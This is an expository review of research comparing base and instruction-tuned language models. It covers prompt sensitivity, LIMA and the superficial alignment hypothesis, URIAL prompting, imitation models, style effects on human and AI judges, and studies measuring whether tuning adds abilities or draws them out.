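T0++, the version of T0 tuned on the most datasets, got 78 percent of the RTE questions right when prompted with "Are we justified in saying" followed by the second sentence, and the same share when prompted with "Is that grammatically correct?" All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that took the grammar question literally would have always answered yes and scored 52.7 percent. T0++ still scored 72 percent when a remark about Middle English inflections replaced the question. It had not been trained on NLI, but a format with two sentences and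 a yes-or-no answer was apparently enough to make it do something close to NLI.

The wording still had some effect. On average, T0++ did significantly better with proper instructions than with any type of bad prompt. The 11-billion-parameter T0 did about as well with mildly misleading prompts as with proper ones, and the 3-billion-parameter T0 was clearly worse only when the prompt had no added text. Sensitivity to the instruction increased with model size and the number of tuning datasets.

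When Webson and Pavlick also fine-tuned models on small numbers of NLI examples, the answer words mattered more than the question. With 32 examples, reversing "yes" and "no" lowered ALBERT's median accuracy by 22 points. The model had evidently learned the meanings of those words in pretraining, and 32 examples were too few to overwrite them.

People also do NLI when a prompt gives them no other task. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023), in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, gave similar prompts to online workers, who scored 79 percent with the irrelevant remark about inflections, compared with 83 percent for T0++. Doing well on irrelevant prompts is therefore poor evidence that a model doesn't understand instructions. Misleading prompts are a better test, because people mostly did the task the prompt named, while T0++ and Flan-T5 tended to do NLI anyway. GPT-4 behaved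 more like people, though not consistently.

In a test on newer models, size strongly affected whether they followed instructions. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, told instruction-tuned Qwen3.5 models to choose a wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. On reading-comprehension questions that it could answer correctly, the 0.8-billion-parameter model still chose the right answer 95.7 percent of the time. The 27-billion-parameter model did so only 4.2 percent of the time. Larger models did not do better on every test. When told to double the answer to an arithmetic problem, the largest model failed more often than the 9-billion-parameter one on one of three datasets.

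The small models may have understood the instruction but been unable to follow it. Farajidizaji and Raina read the multiple-choice answer from the first token, with no written reasoning, so a model had to work out the right option and then avoid it in a single step. Whether or not the small models understood the instruction, results from T0 and a 770-million-parameter T5 are weak evidence of how larger models use instructions.

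### Answers without any instructions

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) deleted the requests from a small, high-quality set of 1,030 requests with answers, then tuned Llama-2-7B on the answers alone. The resulting model followed requests. A language model acting as judge preferred its answers to those of a model tuned on the full pairs 43.3 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean equal quality. The untuned model won only 2.4 percent of the time against the model tuned on the full pairs.

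Llama-2's pretraining data may have included instructions with answers, so Hewitt and colleagues repeated the experiment on OLMo-7B, whose developers had not deliberately included any. The tuned model won 43.7 percent of the time.

To explain this, they checked how often a model satisfies

p(its own answer | request) > p(answer to another request | request).

Base Llama-2 gave a request's own answer a higher probability than an answer to a different request in 80.4 percent of the pairs tested, and the instruction-tuned version did so in 77.4 percent. The base model had already learned which answers go with which requests, but it failed to give them because other continuations, such as a further request, were more probable. Training on answers makes answers in general more probable, and the model then uses what it learned in pretraining to give the right one. This is some of the clearest evidence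 that instruction following, as a general behaviour, is latent in base models.

Tuning worked even when the training answers did not resemble the ones wanted. Hewitt and colleagues tuned Llama-2 on one narrow task at a time, then tested it on general requests.

| Tuned on | Wins against the instruction-tuned model (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 2.4 |
| Mathematical word problems | 23.7 |
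| Poems | 22.9 |
| Short Python programs | 16.9 |
| Recipes | 14.6 |
| Chess games | 2.1 |

The model tuned on poems answered a question about the names of US states in ordinary prose. The exception was the model tuned on chess, which responded to almost everything with a list of moves.

Hewitt and colleagues also got a similar result with no training at all. They multiplied the base model's probability for each next token by a factor from three handwritten rules:

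p(token) ∝ p_base(token) × p_rules(token)

The rules made the model more likely to stop as its answer got longer, discouraged repetition, and raised or lowered the probabilities of 15 particular words by fixed amounts. With them, the judge preferred Llama-2's answers to the instruction-tuned model's 24.4 percent of the time. Rules this simple can't contain knowledge of how to explain kickball or write a recipe, so that knowledge must have come from the base model. But Llama-2 still lost most comparisons, so the rules did not recover everything tuning provides.

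Instructions do seem to make a model more precise. In *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, An, Kim and Kim (2024) repeated the answers-only tuning on newer models, including Llama-3.1-8B, and human raters found most of the responses acceptable. But on requests with several requirements, the Llama model tuned only on answers met 69 percent of the requirements, compared with 77 percent for the one tuned on instruction-answer pairs. When a request called for keywords in brackets after each question, the answers-only model put the keywords before the question.

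### Format effects in newer models

Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, tried a milder version of Kung and Peng's experiment on larger base models released in 2024. They damaged instructions by deleting, shuffling, replacing or misspelling words, usually a quarter of them. Given five solved examples, the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 scored 75.8 percent on the exam questions of Hendrycks and colleagues before tuning, 78.1 percent after tuning on clean instructions, and 78.6 percent after tuning with every instruction damaged. Clean instructions added only 2.3 points, so even useless ones could not have lowered the score much.

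Output format still strongly affects the scores of recent base models. In *How Output Format Confounds Data Quality and Capability in Instruction Tuning* (Gan, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which used Qwen3.5 and Mistral models, changing only the required format moved an untuned model's accuracy by up to 70 points on school science questions. Tuning on a task in one format could add more than 40 points in that format and almost nothing in others. Much of such a gain probably comes from practice at writing answers in a particular way, although a model could also learn a real skill that it can use only in that format.

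Reinforcement learning on mathematics, a different kind of tuning from FLAN's, can produce the same illusion. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) compared saved outputs from four models with about 7 billion parameters, each before and after such training. The trained models showed large gains on general multiple-choice tests when scored by programs that usually looked first for an answer in a marked box. Rescoring the outputs with a program that also accepted answers stated in the text showed that 82 percent of the gain came from formatting. In a pair of 32-billion-parameter models trained with another recipe, almost none of the gain came from formatting, partly because that base model already used the box when asked.

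Learning a format does not explain every gain, even in small models. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that rewarding a 1.5-billion-parameter model for format alone greatly improved its mathematics scores, but rewarding correct answers improved them more. *How2Everything* (2026), which tests whether models can write step-by-step procedures, applied the same tuning to Olmo 3 7B at different stages of its pretraining. The gain from reinforcement learning grew from 3.6 points after a tenth of pretraining to 20.3 at the end. Even a weak model can learn a format, so most of the later gain must have depended on what the model had learned in pretraining. The gain from supervised tuning stayed between 3.4 and 5.4 points, as expected if it taught mostly format.

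### Why FLAN needed its instructions

FLAN lost most of its advantage when its developers tuned it without instructions, which seems to contradict Kung and Peng. They reply that definitions help a model only by specifying which outputs are possible. This can't fully explain FLAN's losses, because some of the largest were in translation and closed-book question answering, tasks that have no list of permitted answers.

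A better explanation is that FLAN's prompts contained no solved examples, so the model could tell only from the instruction whether to translate, summarise or classify a sentence. Kung and Peng's prompts included two solved examples, which showed the model what to do. They also tested Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model tuned on a wide range of requests, with only one example per prompt. Removing the definitions lowered its score by 9.6 points on free-text tasks but by only 3.4 on classification tasks, where the prompts still listed the labels.

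Hewitt and colleagues' result is harder to reconcile with FLAN's, since their model also trained without instructions and then followed them at test time. The results may differ because of what came before the answers in training. FLAN's stripped version learned to treat any text before the answer as material to work on, so it may have processed an instruction as part of the input. Hewitt and colleagues' training examples had no text from the user, so their model learned no such habit that could override what it had learned about requests in pretraining.

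## Tuning on a thousand examples, or on none

Hewitt and colleagues took their 1,030 requests and answers from the training data of LIMA, a model that researchers at Meta and several universities built to find out how little tuning a strong base model needs. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 of these examples, without reinforcement learning. They added the other 30, which are conversations, in a later version. People often liked LIMA's answers as much as those of commercial assistants.

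Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis to explain why so few examples might be enough. Under this hypothesis, a model's knowledge and capabilities, including its ability to write in many formats, are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and alignment, their word for tuning a model into an assistant, teaches it which of those formats to use with people. This is a strong version of the elicitation view.

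### LIMA's thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues collected 400 questions and answers from the Stack Exchange forums, 200 how-to articles from wikiHow and 150 stories from Reddit. They wrote another 200 examples themselves and took 50 from an existing set of language tasks. The requests varied, but the answers all had to sound like one helpful assistant. From Stack Exchange, for example, they kept only highly rated answers of 1,200 to 4,096 characters that avoided the first person.

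The thousand examples still contain a lot of text because their answers are long. The answers total about 685,000 tokens, slightly more than those InstructGPT's raters wrote for almost 13 times as many prompts.

The researchers then gave 300 new prompts to LIMA and five other models, and asked crowd workers whether LIMA's answer was better than, worse than or about equal to each of the others. Crowd workers rated LIMA's answer equal or better in 43 percent of comparisons with GPT-4, 46 percent with Claude, 58 percent with Bard and 65 percent with DaVinci003, which OpenAI trained with RLHF. They preferred GPT-4's answer in the other 57 percent of its comparisons with LIMA.

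The fifth opponent, a version of Alpaca, is the most informative because it used the same LLaMA base model as LIMA. Zhou and colleagues tuned it on 52,000 examples, but the crowd workers still tended to prefer LIMA, so in this comparison the choice of examples mattered more than their number.

Experiments on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA suggested the same. Using up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples did not raise the grades that ChatGPT gave the answers on a scale of 1 to 6. Filtering the examples for quality raised the grades by about half a point.

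LIMA also improved at conversation with very little extra training data. The original version, trained only on single exchanges, failed to do what the user asked in 15 of 42 turns. Adding 30 conversations to the training data reduced this to 1 of 46 and raised the share of excellent replies from 45 to 76 percent. Thirty conversations are hardly enough to teach a model to follow a discussion from scratch, so it must already have had most of this ability.

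However, the test prompts were fairly similar to the training data. The researchers wrote 230 of the 300, and they admit that the writers of the test prompts had talked to the writers of the training prompts. Of 50 sampled test prompts, 43 had a training example in a related format. LIMA failed on 20 percent of 20 prompts without such an example and on 12 percent of the sample, a small difference for so few prompts.

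A more serious limitation is that Zhou and colleagues measured only how good the answers seemed. They did not test LIMA's knowledge or reasoning on questions with fixed answers, although their hypothesis is about both.

### Comparing base and tuned models token by token

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence by checking how often a tuned model chooses a different token from its base model. The tuned model first answers a request, always choosing its most probable token. The researchers then go through the answer one token at a time. At each position t, they give the base model the request and the tuned model's answer up to that point, and look up

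η = the rank of the tuned model's next token in the base model's list, ordered by P_base(token | request, answer up to t − 1).

If η is 1, the base model would have made the same choice, and the position is "unshifted". If η is 2 or 3, the position is "marginal", because the base model might well produce that token when sampling. If η is greater than 3, the position is "shifted".

Suppose the tuned model begins with "Thank you for asking!" The base model may give "Thank" a low probability, so this position counts as shifted. But after "Thank", both models give "you" a high probability.

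Across 1,000 requests to the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-chat, 77.7 percent of positions were unshifted, 14.5 percent were marginal and 7.8 percent were shifted. Lin and colleagues put the shifted share at 5 to 7 percent across three pairs of models. The shifted tokens were mostly words such as "However", "Here" and "sorry", which organise an answer or introduce a refusal. In an answer about a dog breed, "Chihuahua" and most of the facts about its size were unshifted. Shifts were most common near the start of an answer.

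This is good evidence that the base model already had most of the facts in the answers. But the method helps the base model a lot, because at every position the base model continues text that the tuned model wrote. On its own, it might have started by writing another question and never reached the positions where the two models agree. At a rate of 7.8 percent, a 200-token answer contains about 16 shifted tokens, and one near the start can change everything after it.

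The method also gives every token the same weight. One wrong digit in a maths solution ruins the answer but barely affects the percentage of shifted tokens. A low percentage therefore shows that tuning changed few tokens, but not that the changes were unimportant.

### Replacing tuning with a prompt

If tuning mostly changes style, a prompt that demonstrates the style should have much of the same effect. Lin and colleagues tried this with a method called URIAL, which uses the same 1,011-token prompt for every request. The prompt describes a helpful and honest assistant, then gives three requests with example answers: one about renewable energy, one about questioning a suspect, and one about torturing a friend who stole money, which the assistant declines. The answers open warmly, and the two that give advice present it as a list.

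GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded responses to 1,000 requests on a scale of 1 to 5 for qualities such as helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. The average for base Llama-2-7B rose from 2.90 without examples to 4.33 with URIAL, close to Llama-2-chat's 4.47. With URIAL, two stronger base models beat their official tuned versions, Mistral-7B by 4.63 to 4.44 and Llama-2-70B by 4.74 to 4.67.

Style accounted for a large part of the gain. With ordinary examples, which had short, plain answers, Llama-2-7B averaged only 3.18. Its grade for factual accuracy was 3.56 with those examples and 4.16 with URIAL's, though neither prompt supplied the facts needed for the answers. The more detailed style may have helped the model use facts from its training, or the judge may have given higher grades for the style itself.

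In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested URIAL on more models using MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades a model's answers to a request and a follow-up out of 10. The table gives some of their results.

| Base model | First answer, URIAL | First answer, official tuned version | Follow-up, URIAL | Follow-up, official tuned version |
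|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 | 5.55 | 7.21 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL scored higher than tuning on the first answer for only two of the nine models tested, both of which Lin and colleagues had used in their own paper. It scored lower on the follow-up for all nine. The two versions of Mistral suggest that URIAL's early wins were partly due to weak tuning. Between v0.1 and v0.2, the tuned model's first answers improved by 0.75 points, while the prompted base model's got worse. *RIDE* (2025) reports that a base model with restyled examples beat its tuned version on three datasets, but the model was Mistral-7B v0.1, the earlier version.

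The answers to follow-up questions are poor partly because URIAL's examples contain no follow-up questions. When Zhao and colleagues extended the examples to two turns, Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, compared with 7.73 for the official tuned version.

URIAL's success also depended on the settings for choosing each token, which Lin and colleagues had not discussed. Their settings always take the most probable token and penalise repetition. With these settings, base Mistral-7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on first answers without any examples, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. This fits the finding of Hewitt and colleagues that a few simple rules can make a base model follow requests. Much of a base model's apparent inability may come from randomly choosing an unlikely token and then continuing from it.

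Zhao and colleagues compared prompting and tuning using the same high-quality examples. On first answers, the two methods did equally well for Mistral-7B v0.2 with up to 50 examples. For Llama-3.1-8B, prompting was better with 3 to 30 examples, and tuning needed 2,000 or more to match prompting's best score. Adding examples to the prompt stopped helping after about 30, whereas tuning kept improving up to the full 4,000. On follow-ups, tuning was better throughout, even though the examples for both methods were single exchanges.

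A prompt can therefore replace a small amount of tuning, but not the extensive tuning that companies give their models. Newer base models have not changed this. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) tested SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 on mathematics, translation and instruction following. Prompts gave modest gains, smaller than those from training on examples.

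### Small models that imitated ChatGPT

LIMA and URIAL both relied on judgements of how good an answer seems. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) showed how misleading such judgements can be. It appeared in the same month as LIMA.

Many developers were then tuning small open models on ChatGPT's answers, and some claimed to have nearly matched it. To test this, Gudibande and colleagues built their own imitation models. They tuned GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, most of it from conversations that users had posted online.

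About 70 crowd workers compared the answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model had written each answer. They rated about 70 percent of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The researchers write that the quality surprised them.

They then tested the models on the exam questions of Hendrycks and colleagues, on programming problems and on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. Training on the broad imitation data did not improve the base model's score on any of these tests, and sometimes lowered it. The table gives the scores on Natural Questions, where ChatGPT scored 31.

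| Tuning data | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT's answers to questions like those in the test | 22 | 27 |

The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's style instead. When ChatGPT answered with a list, base LLaMA also used one 13 percent of the time, the imitation model 81 percent, and ChatGPT, when asked a second time, 83 percent. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57 percent for base LLaMA to 98 percent for the imitation model. In one example, the imitation model explained a machine learning method as confidently and clearly as ChatGPT, but the explanation was completely wrong. A crowd worker without training in the subject would have had trouble noticing the error.

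The study undermines preference as a measure of ability because ratings rose while test scores did not. Raters had good reason to prefer the tuned models, which stayed on task when the base models often did not, but their ratings did not measure whether a model knew more. The same caution applies to InstructGPT, because raters preferred its 1.3-billion-parameter version to a GPT-3 model that did better on most tests.

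The result also supports the view that ability comes from the base model. If tuning could easily teach new abilities, 150 million tokens from a much stronger model should have taught some. Using a larger base model, however, raised the test scores substantially. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that tuning mainly trains a model to extract knowledge it already has. They also suggest that training a model to copy a stronger one may do harm, because training it to state facts it hasn't learned also trains it to guess.

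The drop on Natural Questions probably exaggerates the harm. As with InstructGPT's losses on reading tests, some of it may come from answers that are longer than the test calls for. Gudibande and colleagues also suspect a mismatch between the conversational data and the tests. Some of the gain in the last row may likewise come from format, because the 6,000 short questions and answers gave the models practice in the right one. They could also have taught the models some facts, so we can't tell from this row whether the tuning added knowledge or drew out what the models already knew.

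### Style in human and machine ratings

Later studies have measured how much style affects ratings. The largest source of data is Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. LMSYS, which runs the site, used a statistical model to separate the effect of an answer's length and formatting from the effect of which model wrote it. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) reports that this changed the models' ranking.

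Its successor, LMArena, later added emoji and emotional tone to the analysis. According to LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, the coefficient for length was about eight times that for headers. Models with an expressive style, such as Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, fell in the ranking, while the plainer Claude 3.7 rose. Developers can evidently tune a model towards what voters like. Meta had customised the experimental Llama "to optimize for human preference", according to an LMArena statement quoted by Willison (2025).

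A longer answer may also be more complete, so an effect of style is not always a bias. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), an analysis of about 137,000 French votes on 116 models, found overlapping effects of formatting, length and language, which make it hard to attribute votes to any one of them. It also notes that the earlier Arena analysis could not separate voters' response to style itself from their response to quality that goes with it.

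Comparing two versions of the same answer avoids this problem. *Judging the Judges* (2026) did this with AI judges, which many studies, including those of Lin and Zhao, use in place of people. Four of the five judges preferred the version with formatting such as headings and bold type to plain prose 73 to 97 percent of the time. Two people who judged 30 of the same pairs chose the formatted version 57 percent of the time. The sample is small, but the gap suggests that AI judges can be much more sensitive to formatting than people are.

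The difference between people and AI judges is less consistent for length. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), which compares their judgements in several languages, found that GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers 11.3 points more than people did, while Qwen2.5-7B favoured them slightly less. People sometimes strongly prefer longer answers too. When judging which of two Hindi answers was more relevant, they chose the longer one 85.6 percent of the time.

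The most extreme example involves LIMA's own data. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 solved problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The LIMA copy got 14.7 percent of the test problems right and the maths copy 46.5 percent. But when GPT-4o compared their answers to those problems, using the instructions from the LIMA paper, it preferred the LIMA copy 84.4 percent of the time and the maths copy less than 1 percent. On questions that require combining two facts, GPT-4o did prefer the more accurate model.

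### Reasoning scores that keep rising with more data

Raghavendra and colleagues also used maths and other tasks with fixed answers to test the superficial alignment hypothesis. They reasoned that if tuning teaches only format, scores should level off after a small number of examples. They tuned models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families on up to 10,000 examples of maths, coding, instruction following or questions that require combining facts.

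The scores kept rising, roughly according to a power law:

P ∝ D^(1/b)

where P is accuracy, D is the number of examples and b is a constant for each model and task. If b were 5, doubling the data would multiply accuracy by 2^(1/5), or about 1.15, which would take a model from 40 to 46 percent. Each further gain of this size requires another doubling. The law can hold only over a limited range, since it gives an accuracy of zero without any examples and eventually exceeds 100 percent.

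To find out what was improving, the researchers had GPT-4o sort the mistakes of models at different stages of tuning. Formatting mistakes fell quickly and then levelled off at about 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts. Mistakes in reasoning and arithmetic kept falling with more data. A test on newly written maths problems showed a similar improvement, so leaked test questions are unlikely to explain the gains.

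This shows that the later gains came from more than formatting, but it doesn't show that tuning taught the models to reason. Raghavendra and colleagues write that models may improve their reasoning or "learn to apply it effectively". They also found that better base models stayed ahead at every amount of tuning data, which suggests that pretraining determined much of their performance.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the hypothesis was never specific about how well a model should perform after a little tuning. Some tasks may need a great deal of information for a very high score, even if a small amount is enough for a good one. They therefore define the hypothesis in terms of the information needed to reach a stated level of performance. On this definition, Llama-3-8B's 46.5 percent after 1,000 maths examples could count as superficial even if its higher score after 7,500 does not.

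The reply makes the disagreement easier to settle, but it also weakens the original claim, because almost any tuning is superficial if the required score is low enough. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure how much information each score requires, but they do not choose a required score.

How much a few examples can improve a model's reasoning also depends on its pretraining. *LIMO* (2025) reports that a model tuned on only 817 maths problems with detailed solutions got 57.1 percent on AIME, a difficult school competition, and 94.8 percent on the MATH benchmark. It attributes these scores to the large amount of mathematics in recent pretraining data and to the room models have to write out long solutions. The model could not have learned enough mathematics from 817 problems to score this high, but it could have learned useful habits from them, such as checking its work.

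Researchers have also repeated Lin and colleagues' token comparison on models trained to reason. In *The Imitation Game* (2026), supervised tuning shifted many tokens, often in formatting and description, while reinforcement learning shifted far fewer, mostly in words important to calculation and reasoning. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) found that reinforcement learning mostly promoted tokens that were already plausible under the base model, but that these few changes mattered for reasoning performance. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) argues that reasoning ability may be less superficial than the earlier work suggested. The share of shifted tokens is a poor guide to how much a model has improved. But the better tokens were already among the base model's likely outputs, which supports elicitation, since the base model would sometimes have produced them without further training.

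It is similarly hard to interpret where tuning changes a model. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared base and tuned models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Tuning changed the last layers, which are closest to the output, much more than the middle ones. But when the researchers tuned only part of a 7-billion-parameter model on maths, tuning the middle layers gave the best result, 37.5 percent on GSM8K, compared with 28 percent for a standard method that adjusts all layers. The large changes near the output might suggest a change in how the model expresses itself, but in this test those layers were not the best ones to train.

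### Learning facts after pretraining

The superficial alignment hypothesis covers knowledge as well as abilities. Raghavendra and colleagues tested the claim about knowledge with 100 news events that took place after Llama-3-8B's pretraining data ended. For each event they wrote a direct question, such as which artist had the most-streamed song on Spotify in 2023, and a harder one that needed a further step, such as who that artist's father is.

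After training on the events, the base model correctly answered 65 of the direct questions and 37 of the harder ones. A copy that had first practised answering questions in steps, using only older facts, correctly answered 81 and 55. Tuning can therefore add facts to a model, and practice beforehand makes them more useful. The experiment covered only a hundred facts, so its results are consistent with the claim that a model learns almost all of its knowledge in pretraining.

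The researchers also put the relevant event in the prompt, which meant the model did not need to recall it. The base model still answered only 49 direct questions, so most of those failures probably had little to do with knowledge. On the harder questions it scored 34, a copy tuned on LIMA's examples scored 48, and the copy trained to answer in steps scored 71. General training as an assistant thus produced 14 points of the 37-point gain, and the other 23 required training on this kind of question.

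## Base models given worked examples or many attempts

An untuned model can often do more than its answer to a bare question shows, so researchers have compared tuned models with base models given either solved examples in the prompt or many attempts at each question. Allowing many attempts is more generous, and the results are harder to interpret.

### Tuned models against base models with solved examples

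Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, tuned 90 models to find out whether instruction tuning gives a model new abilities or only makes it better at interpreting instructions. They started from Mistral-7B and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2. The main runs made one pass through 20,000 examples from 37 of FLAN's 62 datasets, which is light tuning by current standards. They then compared five settings on 21 tasks.

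| Setting | Model | What comes before the question |
|---|---|---|
| Base Direct | Untuned | No examples |
| Gold-Pipeline | Untuned | Solved examples from the task's own training data |
| FLAN Direct | Tuned on FLAN-style instructions | No examples |
| SampleGen Direct | Tuned to write examples of the task along with its answer | No examples |
| SampleGen-Pipeline | Untuned | The examples that the SampleGen model wrote |

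The two SampleGen settings separate understanding a task from solving it. A model that can write sensible examples of an unfamiliar task has understood the request, even if its own answer is wrong. On SocialIQA, a test of social common sense left out of the tuning, the untuned 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 scored 36.9 percent without examples, 54.1 percent with SampleGen's examples and 63.7 percent with real ones. Real examples worked better on 18 of the 21 tasks.

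The next table compares the untuned Llama-2-13B with its FLAN-style version on some of the tasks.

| Task | In the tuning data | Chance | Base, no examples | Base, with examples | Tuned, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (NLI) | Yes | 33 | 33.9 | 37.0 | 80.7 |
| MNLI (NLI) | Yes | 33 | 32.1 | 41.5 | 73.9 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | Yes | 50 | 41.8 | 65.1 | 82.3 |
| SocialIQA | No | 33 | 36.9 | 63.7 | 61.1 |
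| GSM8K (school maths) | No | 25 | 0.7 | 58.2 | 51.0 |
| Logical deduction | No | 20 | 18.9 | 28.7 | 26.6 |
| Strange Stories (social reasoning) | No | 50 | 37.6 | 52.6 | 50.2 |
| Causal judgement | No | 50 | 46.9 | 50.2 | 46.5 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | No | 14 | 14.6 | 14.0 | 13.2 |

The bottom six tasks belonged to none of the clusters used in tuning. On all six, the base model with examples did slightly better than the tuned model without them, as the elicitation view predicts. According to *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi, 2026), both models draw on the relevant part of their training, but a base model needs examples to identify it, while a tuned model can identify it from the instruction. Both models scored close to chance on the last three tasks, however, so only the first three give the idea much support. The GSM8K scores are also not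 comparable with most other GSM8K scores, since a chance level of 25 percent suggests that the model could choose from four answers.

On the top three tasks, the tuned model scored 17 to 44 points higher than the base model did with worked examples. The tuned model had been trained on these tasks.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues measured the effect of this practice by varying the tuning data. A Llama-2-13B tuned only on text-writing tasks, such as translation and summarising, scored 37.6 percent on MNLI. Tuning on every task cluster except NLI raised the score to 51.2 percent. Adding one related NLI task to those clusters raised it to 56.5, and adding MNLI's own training data instead raised it to 64.8. Scores rose as the tuning data became more similar to the test, but the trend was not statistically significant with so few target tasks.

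The model tuned without any NLI tasks still beat the base model given worked examples, by 51.2 to 41.5. The pattern was similar for FLAN and T0. Other tasks may have taught these models to compare sentences, but few-shot prompts are poor at eliciting this skill, as XLNet's results showed.

### Does a correlation show a ceiling?

The paper's main argument rests on the order of the scores. Bigoulaeva and colleagues ranked the tasks from worst to best for each setting and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation:

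ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a task's two ranks and n is the number of tasks. A ρ of 1 means that two models rank the tasks identically, and a ρ of 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. They found significant correlations between tuned models and base models with examples for all three base models. From this they concluded that pretraining limits what a tuned model can do, just as it limits the base model.

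For Llama-2-13B, the tuned model's average scores correlate with the base model's at a ρ of about 0.68 when the base model is given solved examples, and 0.46 when it isn't. Scoring could explain some of this correlation, since guessing earns 50 percent on a yes/no task but 14 percent on a task with seven options. Subtracting the chance level on the 14 tasks with a fixed set of answers gives correlations of 0.70 and 0.35. So the tuned model does tend to be strong on the same tasks as the base model with solved examples.

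However, a correlation between base and tuned scores doesn't show that the base model limits what tuning can achieve. If tuning added 20 points to every score, the order of the tasks would stay the same and ρ would be 1, yet the tuned model would be far above the supposed limit. The correlation could also arise because some tasks are hard for every model, just as pupils at different schools usually find the same exam papers difficult.

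If the correlation reflects what Llama-2 in particular learned in pretraining, the tuned Llama-2-13B should match its own base model much better than it matches another company's. A rough check of the published scores shows little difference. With solved examples, the tuned Llama has a ρ of 0.68 with its own base model and 0.65 with the untuned Mistral-7B. The two companies probably trained on much the same web text, so their models may still share a limit. But the correlation is not enough to distinguish such a limit from ordinary task difficulty.

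A different experiment in the paper comes closer to showing a real limit of instruction tuning. When the researchers translated the SocialIQA prompts into Scottish Gaelic, the tuned model and the base model with examples both fell to about 34 percent, barely above the 33 percent expected from guessing. Tuning in other languages had not made up for whatever Gaelic was missing from pretraining. This result is unsurprising, and it is weak evidence about skills that the tuning data did cover.

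### Base models that beat their tuned versions

In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) tested eight pairs of base and tuned models, from 0.6 billion to a trillion parameters. They counted a problem as solved if any of 20 answers was right. On GSM8K, when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning but gave no solved examples, the base version of Llama3-70B scored 32.67 points higher than the tuned version.

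| Model | Tuned, no examples | Base, no examples | Tuned, 8 examples | Base, 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 61.9 | 56.7 | 81.3 | 73.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.9 | 97.7 | 96.1 | 93.0 |
| Llama3-70B | 58.2 | 90.8 | 91.5 | 95.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 69.9 | 96.6 | 95.8 | 97.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.6 | 98.9 | 95.8 | 97.9 |

Eight worked examples raised the tuned Llama3-70B's score from 58.2 to 91.5 percent. The examples can't have taught it school arithmetic, so its low score without them must come mostly from how the researchers ran the test.

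The base and tuned models generated their 20 attempts differently. For the base models, the researchers took the 20 most probable first tokens and let the model continue from each, always choosing the most probable next token, which produced 20 answers with different openings. The tuned models answered 20 times at a temperature of 0.05, so low that the answers are nearly always the same.

The difference matters a great deal. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

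pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that is right 11 percent of the time has about a 90 percent chance (1 − 0.89^20) of being right at least once in 20 independent attempts. A model that repeats the same answer gains almost nothing from extra attempts. The base models' 20 openings are not independent draws, but they still gave those models many more chances to be right.

The answer formats also differed. A tuned model had to put its reasoning and answer into JSON, a structured data format. The base models wrote freely, and a small helper model extracted the first answer from their text. Munjal and colleagues say they left a test with identical sampling for later work.

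Even the choice of grading program could change the outcome. On MATH-500, a set of harder problems, the base Qwen3-14B led its tuned version by 10.8 points under one grader and by 0.8 under another. One of the graders marked a correct fraction wrong because the model wrote it with a slightly different formatting command.

Base models also did better on most of a set of medical calculations, by up to 33 points. The largest lead is suspect because the paper reports identical scores in six of seven categories for the base versions of Llama-3B and SmolLM-3B, two unrelated models.

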